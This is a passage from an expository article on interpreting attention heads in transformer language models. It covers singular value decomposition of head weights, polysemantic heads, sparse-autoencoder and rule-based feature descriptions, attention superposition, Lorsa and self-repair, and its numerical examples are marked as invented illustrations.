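Singular value decomposition, or SVD, offers a way to study the QK part without tokens. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms. For a head's QK matrix, the sum is

W_QK = λ₁q₁k₁ᵀ + λ₂q₂k₂ᵀ + …,

where each qᵢ is a direction in the residual stream at the token that attends, each kᵢ is a direction at the token it may attend to, and λᵢ is a positive number called the singular value. The directions qᵢ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the kᵢ. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs. The raw attention score is the sum of their contributions. To get one pair's contribution, we multiply λᵢ by how far the first token's vector points along qᵢ and how far the second's points along kᵢ. In this invented example, the head has two pairs:

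| Pair | Singular value | Attending token along q | Attended token along k | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Almost all of the score comes from the second pair, although its singular value is much smaller. A singular value measures how strongly the head responds to a pair of directions when both are present, but not how often or how strongly they occur.

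The OV matrix splits in the same way, into directions that the head reads from the attended token and directions that it writes. Elhelo and Geva credit Millidge and Black with using a language model in 2022 to label singular vectors of attention heads and MLP matrices from the tokens they project to. Elhelo and Geva object that this approach does not link a head's inputs to its outputs, whereas a row of M does. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) extends the use of singular vectors to the heads of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, also without running the model on data.

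### Why should these directions mean anything?

SVD works on any matrix, including a random one, so a singular vector need not correspond to a feature that the model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when it does. They trained a toy model with one attention head and 20 features in a 10-dimensional space. The head had to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the first token and another in the second. After training, its QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the matching pair of singular vectors pointed along the two features.

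The result makes sense because the simplest matrix that gives a high score to one pair of features, and no score to others, is a single term λqkᵀ with q and k along those features. Training provably leads to exactly this alignment if the features point evenly in all directions, and to approximate alignment if they interfere only slightly. In a larger toy model, a head learned 20 pairs of features, and all of them lined up with singular vectors.

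In a real model, nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, and only a few features make a head attend to a token, then a few pairs of singular vectors should account for most of the attention score. They checked this on heads from the IOI circuits of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. In Pythia, one to four pairs were typically enough to cover the gap between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, a few pairs no longer accounted for most of the score.

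This is good evidence that the directions are special, but the count of one to four can understate how many contribute. Counting stops once the largest contributions reach the total, even if many smaller ones cancel each other out. The count also comes from heads that researchers already knew were important for one task.

The largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values, as in the invented example. Anyone who labels only the pairs with the largest singular values may therefore miss the ones that contribute most on a given text.

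Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found something similar in head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers. Its first singular direction responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a text as to later ones. The seventh separates names (average +3.5) from action words such as "went" and "gave" (average −4.4). The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. A label based on the top three directions would have left out both name-related directions.

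The team also trained a mask to find which singular directions in the whole model matter for the IOI task. For most matrices, the masked-out directions received activations from an altered sentence. With about 9% of the directions kept, accuracy was 0.70, against 0.79 for the full model. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values instead reproduced the model's predictions much less closely. The mask doesn't show what each direction does, and the team says the causal role of individual directions remains unclear.

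Another difficulty is that singular vectors are not always well determined by the weights. If two singular values are equal, the corresponding singular vectors can rotate within the plane they span and still give the same matrix. If the values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can replace both vectors with mixtures of the two. In either case, a label for one of the vectors describes an arbitrary choice.

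### The "Halloween pumpkin" head

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, used singular vectors to label all 512 heads of Llama 3.2 1B. For each head, they took the top three singular vectors for each of query, key, value (what the head reads) and output (what it writes). The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they labelled both directions of each, 12,288 in total.

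To label each direction, they then used a method developed for SAE features. They ran the model on five million tokens of text, measured how strongly the residual stream pointed along each direction, and gave an explainer the 16 examples with the highest values. The weights therefore determine which directions get a label, but the explainer bases the labels on text.

To score a label, a language model uses it to sort through 28 examples, eight that activate the direction and 20 random ones, and pick out the eight. The F1 score combines the share of its picks that are correct with the share of the eight that it finds. Cho and colleagues give a random baseline of 0.143, which is low, since picking all 28 examples would score 0.44.

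One of their clearest cases is head 25 in layer 11:

| Direction | What the label mentions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second query direction | Religious and cultural festivals, especially Christmas | 0.96 |
| Second key direction | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
| First value direction, reversed | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
| Second value direction, reversed | Pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |

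In one example text, this head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Cho and colleagues conclude that it writes information about Halloween at "pumpkin", so that later layers treat the word as a Halloween pumpkin rather than a vegetable. When they set the singular value of the second query-key pair to zero, the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened, as expected from the labels.

The ablation confirms that this pair contributes to the attention in this example. Cho and colleagues don't report whether it also made the model less likely to continue with Halloween-related words, so it doesn't test the rest of the explanation. The labels in the table describe what the head responds to, but the output directions determine what it writes. The same head also has other singular vectors that seem to deal with position, so "Halloween pumpkin head" describes only part of it.

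Cho and colleagues warn that high F1 scores don't prove a direction is meaningful, since explainers can write plausible labels even for random features. Many of their own labels scored zero. They suggest that some directions capture abstract functions that an explainer cannot recognise from the words in the examples. Some directions may also have several meanings, or none.

The calculation also leaves out position. Llama models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position, so the attention score depends on more than the product of the query and key weights. Franco and colleagues found that singular vectors can still match features in a toy model with such rotations. This makes the approach reasonable but doesn't validate the labels in Llama.

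### Comparing heads by their directions

Names put heads into separate categories, but two heads can be similar without being the same, so Cho and colleagues also gave every head a position in a continuous space, based on its top query and key directions, q₁ and k₁. To measure the distance between two heads, they subtract one head's λ₁q₁k₁ᵀ from the other's and take the overall size of the resulting matrix. Reversing the signs of both q₁ and k₁ doesn't change this distance.

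If the distance reflects function, nearby heads should attend to similar tokens. Cho and colleagues compared the attention of all 130,816 pairs of heads on 256 sentences and found that nearby heads did have slightly more similar patterns. The correlation was statistically significant, but with so many pairs even a very weak one would be. For now, the map is too crude to replace names for the heads. The researchers suggest that the distances work poorly between layers because the same direction may mean different things in different layers. Using only the top pair of directions probably also hurts, because smaller singular values often matter.

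### What weights and text each miss

Text samples miss rare functions. Hayes and colleagues based their programs on very simple children's stories, which would rarely trigger a head like the one in Pythia that maps "caries" to "dental". That mapping is immediately visible in the head's weights.

A head's weights show what it can do, but not how often it does it. Head 8.11 can copy almost any name, but on some prompts it rarely does. A head may also have a clear pattern in its token table but nearly always attend to an attention sink. Someone who reads only the weights could give that head an important-sounding label, while a short run on text would show that it is mostly idle.

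Some heads' functions are hard to see from either the weights or the text. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 responded to hidden information about Zambia at the word "a". The text did not reveal this information, and a table like M would not either, because a token's row in it is the same in every context.

A fuller description would combine a label for where a head attends, tested on text, with a label for what it writes, taken from the weights. The published sets of labels cannot be combined this way because they cover different models. The MAPS labels, written by GPT-4o, are for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and Hayes and colleagues' programs are for BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 3B.

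## Does an attention head have one job?

A single name suits a head only if the head does one thing. MAPS, which analyzes weights, matched some heads to relations from more than one category, so those heads may do more than one thing.

An early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a clear example on real text. Researchers knew it as a "line width" head, which attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model work out the current line's length. Luger and colleagues looked at the same head on general text and found two more behaviours. When the tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first. It also connects the parts of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret". Most of the examples they saw fitted one of the three behaviours, and the head's queries, keys and outputs also fell into separate clusters.

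Even a correct list of behaviours can miss details. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Their earlier examples had not revealed this limit.

Having several jobs is less of a problem for a head than for a neuron. A neuron has only one output vector, so later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its jobs. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition because it can write a different vector for each job, but they have not determined whether this head is an example.

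### Finding features in a layer's output

Browsing heads one at a time is slow, and the result depends on which examples the researcher happens to see. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took a more systematic approach. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads averages its value vectors into a vector of 64 numbers. The researchers joined these 12 vectors, before the output weights act on them, into one list of 768 numbers, and trained an SAE for each layer to rebuild this list from a dictionary of 24,576 features (49,152 in two of the layers). They used one SAE per layer rather than one per head because several heads may write parts of the same feature. On average, 3 to 21 features are active at once, depending on the layer.

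Each dictionary vector also has 768 numbers, 64 for each head. To estimate how much a feature depends on head k, the researchers divide the length of that head's part by the total length of all 12 parts:

share of head k = ‖dₖ‖ / (‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d₁₂‖).

If the parts for three heads have lengths 3, 1 and 1 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 60%.

This share is the same for every text. To find which heads and tokens activate a feature on a particular text, the researchers use direct feature attribution. The SAE calculates a feature's activation by taking the dot product of the layer's output with an "encoder" vector, adding a constant, and setting negative values to zero. The dot product is a sum with one term per head. Each head's vector is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so the head's term splits into one contribution per token. Each contribution is the attention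 weight times the dot product of the token's value vector with the head's part of the encoder vector.

In this invented example, the text is "blackboard and black", and a feature for "'board' comes next" is active at the second "black". The layer has two heads, and neither attends to the current token.

| Token attended to | Head A: weight × dot product | Head B: weight × dot product | Both heads |
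|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.05 |
| board | 0.8 × 5 = 4.00 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 4.20 |
| and | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 4.05 | 0.35 | 4.40 |

Head A provides 92% of the activation, and the token "board" provides 95%, so the feature comes mainly from head A attending to "board", as an induction head would. Kissane and colleagues found a real feature like this in a two-layer test model. One induction head accounted for 94% of the variation in its activation, and most of the variation came from earlier "board" tokens.

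### All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

The team then inspected every head in GPT-2 small. For each head, one researcher took the ten features in which that head had the largest share. He looked at the texts that most activated these features, the tokens they came from and the words they promoted, and noted whether the features had anything in common.

| The head's top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
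| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| In two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

Only 14 of the 144 heads passed the strictest test, which led the team to estimate that about 90% have at least two jobs. Among the apparently single-purpose heads, 6.9 and 7.10 are induction heads, 4.11 is a previous-token head, 8.1 copies prepositions from earlier in the text, and 10.10 completes capital letters. Head 9.9, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit, copies words that are usually names. Some of these jobs are loosely defined. For example, the description of head 9.0 covers what is happening to time, where focus should be, and actions done to eyes.

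Kissane and colleagues treat their 90% estimate as a lower bound, because one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second job, while ten related features are only weak evidence that it has no other. However, the estimate could be too high if the SAE learned misleading features, or if other heads contribute much of a feature that the researcher assigned to one head. The researcher also had to judge which features were related. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 seem to track the topic of a text and promote words that fit it. He counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but "tracks the topic" could also be one job. The estimate is therefore rough and depends on one person's fairly strict standard.

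The team confirmed one case without SAEs. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. The team wrote test texts for both tasks and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 had the largest effect on the model's predictions in both tasks.

### Two induction heads that looked alike

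Features can also reveal differences between heads with the same label. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and it was unclear why the model would need both. The top features of head 5.1 were active when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text, as in "A B C … A B". For head 5.5, one matching token was usually enough.

Kissane and colleagues checked this difference. On random tokens, head 5.1's attention to the token that should come next rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 once the match was at least two tokens long. Head 5.5 already reached 0.7 with a one-token match. They then took real texts with longer matches and changed one token so that the match was only one token long. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

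The features also helped explain how the model represents the position of the repeated name in the IOI task, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. The S-inhibition heads pass this position on, and features in layer 5 suggested that the model records it as whether the name came before or after "and" in a phrase like "Mary and John".

To test this, the team replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences had different names and extra text that shifted every position, but kept the name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of the logit difference, where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. When the only change was "alongside" instead of "and", it retained 43%.

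### Several tasks, one job?

A head that matters for several tasks may do the same job in all of them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task about coloured objects. In the coloured-objects task, the prompt describes, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require the model to find a repeated word and copy the right item from a list.

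In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for IOI and the colour task contain 32 heads in total and share 25 of them, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition, and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in how they select what to copy. In IOI, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the wrong name. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about.

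The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they attend to all the colours and don't help. GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6% of the answers right. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This shows that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colours as well as names. Because the researchers chose which colours the heads attended to, it doesn't show that the model could have solved the task by itself.

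The overlap is much smaller for less similar tasks. The colour circuit contains only 4 of the 18 components in a circuit for comparing years and 4 of the 16 in a circuit for recalling capital cities. The overlap also shrinks in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, the IOI and colour tasks share five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the important heads still act as mover heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that heads will be reused in a new setting, and notes that its own two tasks both end in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may only be handling the answer format.

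A mover head that copies names in one task and colours in another arguably does the same job in both. Head 10.7 is the best-documented case of this kind, since McDougall and colleagues could replace its task-specific labels with one, copy suppression. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a few heads in newer translation-capable models, such as EuroLLM 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, are useful for different relations between words, language directions and linguistic phenomena, and suggests that their outputs have something in common across the tasks.

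In other cases, it is hard to tell whether a head has one general job or several specific ones, partly because a description broad enough to cover everything the head does may be too vague to test. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. The head seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, which might be a correct answer, the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key weights map features for "this is the relevant content" close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one job, but they are not fully convinced because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

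However, poor descriptions don't account for all polysemantic heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports on small transformers trained on sequences that combine several independent processes, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had to compute. The models kept information about each process in a separate part of the residual stream. Even so, some heads specialised in one process while others contributed to several.

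### Describing features with rules

Direct feature attribution takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to a token. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar et al., 2025) includes the attention step. It describes each feature in a head's output with rules about the features in its input. Like MAPS, the method calculates scores from the model's weights, but it uses features instead of tokens and also covers the QK part.

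Before the output weights act on it, the head's output at token t is

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ W_V xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the residual stream at token i, aₜᵢ is the attention weight from t to i, and W_V contains the value weights. An SAE for the residual stream approximates each xᵢ as a sum of input features, Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ)dₖ, where fₖ(xᵢ) is the activation of feature k and dₖ is its direction. Let u be the encoder vector of the output feature. Substituting the sum for xᵢ gives

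yₜ·u = Σᵢ aₜᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) (dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u).

The last bracket is the *value score* of input feature k. Attending to a token with that feature raises the output feature's activation if the score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative.

The same substitution works for the raw attention score, but both tokens now have features. If q stands for a feature of the attending token and k for a feature of the attended one, then, leaving out the division by √d,

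xₜᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xᵢ = Σ_q Σₖ f_q(xₜ) fₖ(xᵢ) (d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ).

The last bracket is the pair's *attention score*, which measures how strongly a token with feature q attends to a token with feature k. A high score for one token reduces the attention weight of the others.

If both scores are positive, the pair forms a skip-gram rule, which predicts that the output feature is active when one token appears anywhere after another. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, one output feature is active on "then" when "If" appeared earlier. The value score of "If" is 0.139, and its attention score with "then" is 0.132.

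An absence rule applies when another word attracts attention without activating the feature. A different first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, except when they contain "twitter":

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score of "twitter" is close to zero, so its main effect is to draw attention away from "://". Suppose the input activations scale the attention scores of "://" and "twitter" to 7.9 and 9.7, and their value scores to 1.19 and −0.07, and the head attends to nothing else. Without "twitter", the output feature gets 1.19. With it, "://" keeps only 14% of the attention, and the output feature gets 0.14 × 1.19 − 0.86 × 0.07, or about 0.11.

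A list of top examples would be unlikely to reveal this rule. It would contain many web addresses, and neither a person nor an explainer would have reason to notice that none of them contained "twitter". They would probably label the feature "end of a web address", and only an address containing "twitter" would show that the label was wrong.

Counting rules depend on how often a word appears. One first-layer feature, for example, tends to activate more strongly when "games" appears several times. A head can count by dividing its attention between the occurrences of the word and the first token of the text. If all these tokens have the same raw score, one "games" gets half of the attention, and three together get three quarters. Friedman and colleagues found only a few such rules.

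### How well do the rules fit?

To extract the rules, Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. The input SAE has 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature, so they kept only the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 features of the attending token with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by their scores or by their estimated effect on a small set of texts. They then predicted that the output feature is active if the text matches any of the top pairs.

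About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. The fit was generally worse in later layers, where features also needed more rules. The researchers suspect that the input features are part of the cause. They also assume that the same input feature attracts the head's attention and activates the output feature, which need not be true. For example, if a feature is active when the previous word is an adjective, the head attends to that word because of its position, while the output depends on whether it is an adjective.

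Many features also have "distractors", words that act like "twitter" in the example. Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor for most features, and found them more often in later layers. Their paper gives two figures for the share of first-layer features that have one, over a quarter and over a third. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor, and the feature's activation is lower in these texts on average. Adding a distractor to the start of a text lowered the activation, and each additional copy lowered it further.

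Their test of the skip-gram rules is poor at detecting such exceptions. It compares texts on which a feature is most active with random texts on which it is inactive, and random texts rarely contain a Twitter address. A rule that omits the exception therefore scores almost as well as one that includes it. The good results show that skip-gram rules can identify a feature's typical contexts, but not that they correctly exclude the exceptions.

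### The cost of smaller units

Features are usually easier to label than whole heads. Kissane and colleagues considered 80% of the features they sampled in GPT-2 small interpretable, though they checked only 30 per layer, and the share ranged from 60% to 97%. But GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, while the team's dictionaries for it contain 344,064 features. Labelling them all would cost about $16,000 at the 4.6 cents that Transluce paid per neuron. Friedman and colleagues' dictionaries contain 294,912 features, so 100 rules for each would total over 29 million for a small model from 2019.

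The labels also depend on how well the dictionary represents the model. In the IOI task, Kissane and colleagues could replace the attention output of any one layer from 1 to 6 with its SAE reconstruction and get about the same logit difference. The SAEs made noticeable errors in layer 0 and in the later layers, which contain the S-inhibition heads and name movers, so the team could not trace the whole circuit through features. Ahmad and colleagues split heads into separate subfunctions using singular vectors, which avoid this problem because they need no trained dictionary.

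Describing smaller units can also split a job that is easier to understand as a whole. In the two-layer test model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features that came mostly from a single induction head, each likely to promote a different token. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction. "Continues repeated patterns" describes what those 450 have in common better than a separate label for each would.

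Luger and colleagues explain that this happens because each SAE feature writes in only one direction, while a head that copies any token has to write in many. They would prefer to split a head into smaller heads, each with its own QK and OV parts. The line-width head would probably become three units, and the answer-selection head would remain one. But they don't yet know how to find such units for a whole attention layer.

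## What happens when several heads share one job?

Splitting a head into smaller units works only if each job is contained in one head. But several heads may each do only part of a job. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that are spread across several neurons.

### Two heads, three phrases

A single head that completes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay", because its OV part writes the same vector for "keep" in both cases. Two heads together can complete even three such phrases correctly if "in", "at" and "on" attend to "keep" with different strengths.

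In an invented example, head A adds 10 to the logit of "up", 8 to "mind", 5 to "bay" and −10 to "going" when it attends fully to "keep". Head B, also attending fully to "keep", adds −10 to "up", 5 to "bay", 8 to "track" and 10 to "going". Any attention not on "keep" goes to a sink token, for which the heads write nothing.

| Current token | A's weight on "keep" | B's weight on "keep" | up | mind | bay | track | going |
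|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | **5.6** | 5 | 2.4 | −4 |
| at | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | **5** | 4 | 0 |
| on | 0.3 | 0.7 | −4 | 2.4 | 5 | **5.6** | 4 |

The right word always gets the highest total. But head A on its own always promotes "up" most, and head B always promotes "going" most, so someone reading their weights would label them "completes *keep up*" and "completes *keep going*". Both labels look sensible, but neither matches any of the three phrases that the heads complete together. The ratio between the two attention weights distinguishes the phrases, and nobody can see that ratio by looking at one head.

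### What the toy models showed

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan looked for this kind of sharing in small one-layer transformers. They trained the models on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. In a skip-trigram, as in the rules for "keep", token C follows token B if token A appeared earlier. When the data contained more incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, at least two heads shared each skip-trigram. The researchers therefore advised caution about studying a head in isolation.

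Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a simpler model with two heads solves the task. In the "keep" example, the first head attends from "in" to itself and promotes "mind", whether or not "keep" came earlier. The second head attends to "keep" if it is there, and then writes nothing. If "keep" is missing, the second head also attends to "in" and subtracts exactly what the first head added. Together, the heads promote "mind" only if "keep" came earlier, and two heads are enough to do this for a large number of skip-trigrams. In trained models, each head takes the first role for some skip-trigrams and the second for others. The Anthropic team was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word for this. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up by outside researchers, objected more bluntly that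 a one-layer attention model is not a set of skip-trigrams, so nobody should expect it to keep them apart.

A different toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), gave a cleaner result. The researchers invented five attention patterns, each with its own OV weights, and trained a model to combine them into two heads with as little error as possible. The five patterns spread out in the plane of the two heads much as features spread out over neurons in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This happened mostly when the OV weights were sparse, with few nonzero entries. The model's task was also easier than a real model's, because it received the five patterns ready-made and only had to add them up in different proportions, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys.

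### Signs of sharing in a real model

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described Anthropic's attempts to find attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a "multitoken transcoder", a network that predicts a layer's output from its input using a dictionary of 100,000 features. Each feature moves from token to token along its own attention pattern, a fixed mixture of the patterns of the layer's heads. For example, one feature might use 0.6 of head 2's pattern and 0.4 of head 7's.

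The researchers then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. It isn't stronger because a feature that can draw on every head has more freedom to fit the data, and because the transcoder builds its patterns in the same way as the toy model it was meant to test.

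Jobs may also be spread across several layers. The team trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with two autoencoders trained on one layer each. The joint autoencoder reached the same error with about half as many active features. If this is typical, even a perfect account of one attention layer would describe only part of some jobs.

None of this explained why heads attend where they do, which the team called its biggest remaining question. The team tried to express attention scores as interactions between pairs of query and key features. Nearly all of the method's success came from about a thousand induction features, including some for surnames and for syllables starting with C or K, and adding more features did not help. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later explained attention patterns through interactions between features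 and added the results to attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output on one prompt.

### Replacing 32 heads with 32,768 units

If heads share jobs, a researcher could replace them with many more units, hoping that each does a single job. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a wide attention layer but could not get it to train well. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) later succeeded with a more restricted design called Lorsa ("low-rank sparse attention"), described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*.

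Lorsa receives the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Each of its units reads one direction from the residual stream and writes in one direction, whereas a head in Llama 3.1 8B can write in 128. A unit's activation is therefore a single number at each token, like a neuron's. At every token, Lorsa keeps only the units with the highest activations.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
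|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | 6,144 | 32,768 |
| Units active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK parts in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

Groups of 64 or 128 units share the same QK part, so the units are not fully independent. He et al. would have preferred a small QK part for each unit, but the error rose sharply when they made the QK parts smaller than those of the original heads, or used fewer QK parts than the layer had heads. Deciding where to attend seems to take many directions at once. An induction head, for example, has to recognise a match for any token.

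Many of the units are narrower versions of heads that already had names. In Pythia-160M, the researchers found separate induction units for last names, for abbreviations and for the word "you". They also found units for successors, copy suppression and attention sinks. In Llama 3.1 8B, some units attend to words on one topic, such as the presidency, from every later token in the sentence.

In Llama, several arithmetic units can divide one job. On the prompt "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the final token. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three units do the same for 62. One responds to numbers ending in 2, one to numbers from 55 to 99, and one to numbers from 38 to 63.

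#### Are the units easier to describe than heads?

He et al. scored Lorsa's units with OpenAI's method, using GPT-4o as both explainer and simulator. They compared the scores with those of SAE features of the attention output in Pythia-160M, in 24 tests across the layers. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six tests, significantly lower in three, and not significantly different in the other 15. Scores for both fell in deeper layers. The comparison did not include ordinary heads, so we can't tell from it whether Lorsa's units are easier to describe than the heads they replace.

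The researchers also calculated how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa unit, and counted how many heads are needed to account for 90% of it. About half the units in Pythia-160M come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the remaining quarter from three or more. (The main text instead says that about 25% of units are spread over several heads.) Such sharing doesn't necessarily make a label wrong. For example, the unit for "you" comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads.

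Lorsa has other weaknesses. Most of its units are never or almost never active, which wastes most of the computation. He et al. also failed in early attempts to find units that work together across layers, as a previous-token head and an induction head do. Luger et al. object that Lorsa, like SAEs, splits jobs such as copying across many units.

#### Successors

The 2026 conference version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds a previously unnamed type of unit, a "subtoken" induction head that works on characters. The same group has since combined Lorsa units with transcoders for the MLP layers. Neuronpedia users can generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that contain both, according to the site's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Llama 3.1 8B remains the main example of a larger model with published Lorsa results.

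*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further to make its attention sparse, instead of replacing its heads. After this training, substantially fewer heads account for 90% of GPT-2's and OLMo's behaviour on a copying task. The training also nearly eliminates attention sinks in GPT-2 from layer 5 onward. Labels for these heads may well be easier to write, but they describe the retrained model and may not hold for the original.

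### Why removing a head can seem harmless

Heads can also share a job through self-repair, in which one component does the job and others compensate only when it is missing. In attention superposition, by contrast, each head does part of the job all the time.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on another prompt. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

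The following invented case has the same proportion. A head contributes 2.0 to the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. A researcher removes it, and the other contributions change as follows:

| Source | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A later head | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Late MLP neurons | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Everything else | 8.0 | 8.4 | +0.4 |
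| Logit difference | 9.6 | 9.0 | −0.6 |

Removing the head has a net effect of only 0.6, because self-repair adds back 1.4 of the head's 2.0 contribution. If a label for what depends on the head were based on this ablation, it would understate the head's contribution by 70%. Ranking heads by ablation could also put them in the wrong order, because a second head that contributes only 0.8 but has no backup would look more important than the first.

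Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The head contributes 2.0 when the model runs normally, and the model loses 0.6 without it. McGrath and colleagues conclude that measuring the damage from an ablation is not enough without also checking what changed in the later layers. They add that the model may be more likely to repair the loss of more important components.

### Where the repair comes from

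In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads and tested the models on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

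They identified two causes that involve no backup head, the first of which is rescaling. Before the unembedding step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that is left becomes larger, as in the row for "everything else". This offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though the researchers treat that figure as a rough guide. They also examined the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most. Rescaling increased what was left on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

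The second cause is "erasure". Some neurons respond to what a head writes by partly cancelling it. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and such a neuron then subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy-suppression heads have the same effect. A few neurons often cause much of the erasure. In Llama 7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible vary between prompts, so a researcher cannot simply list them and switch them off.

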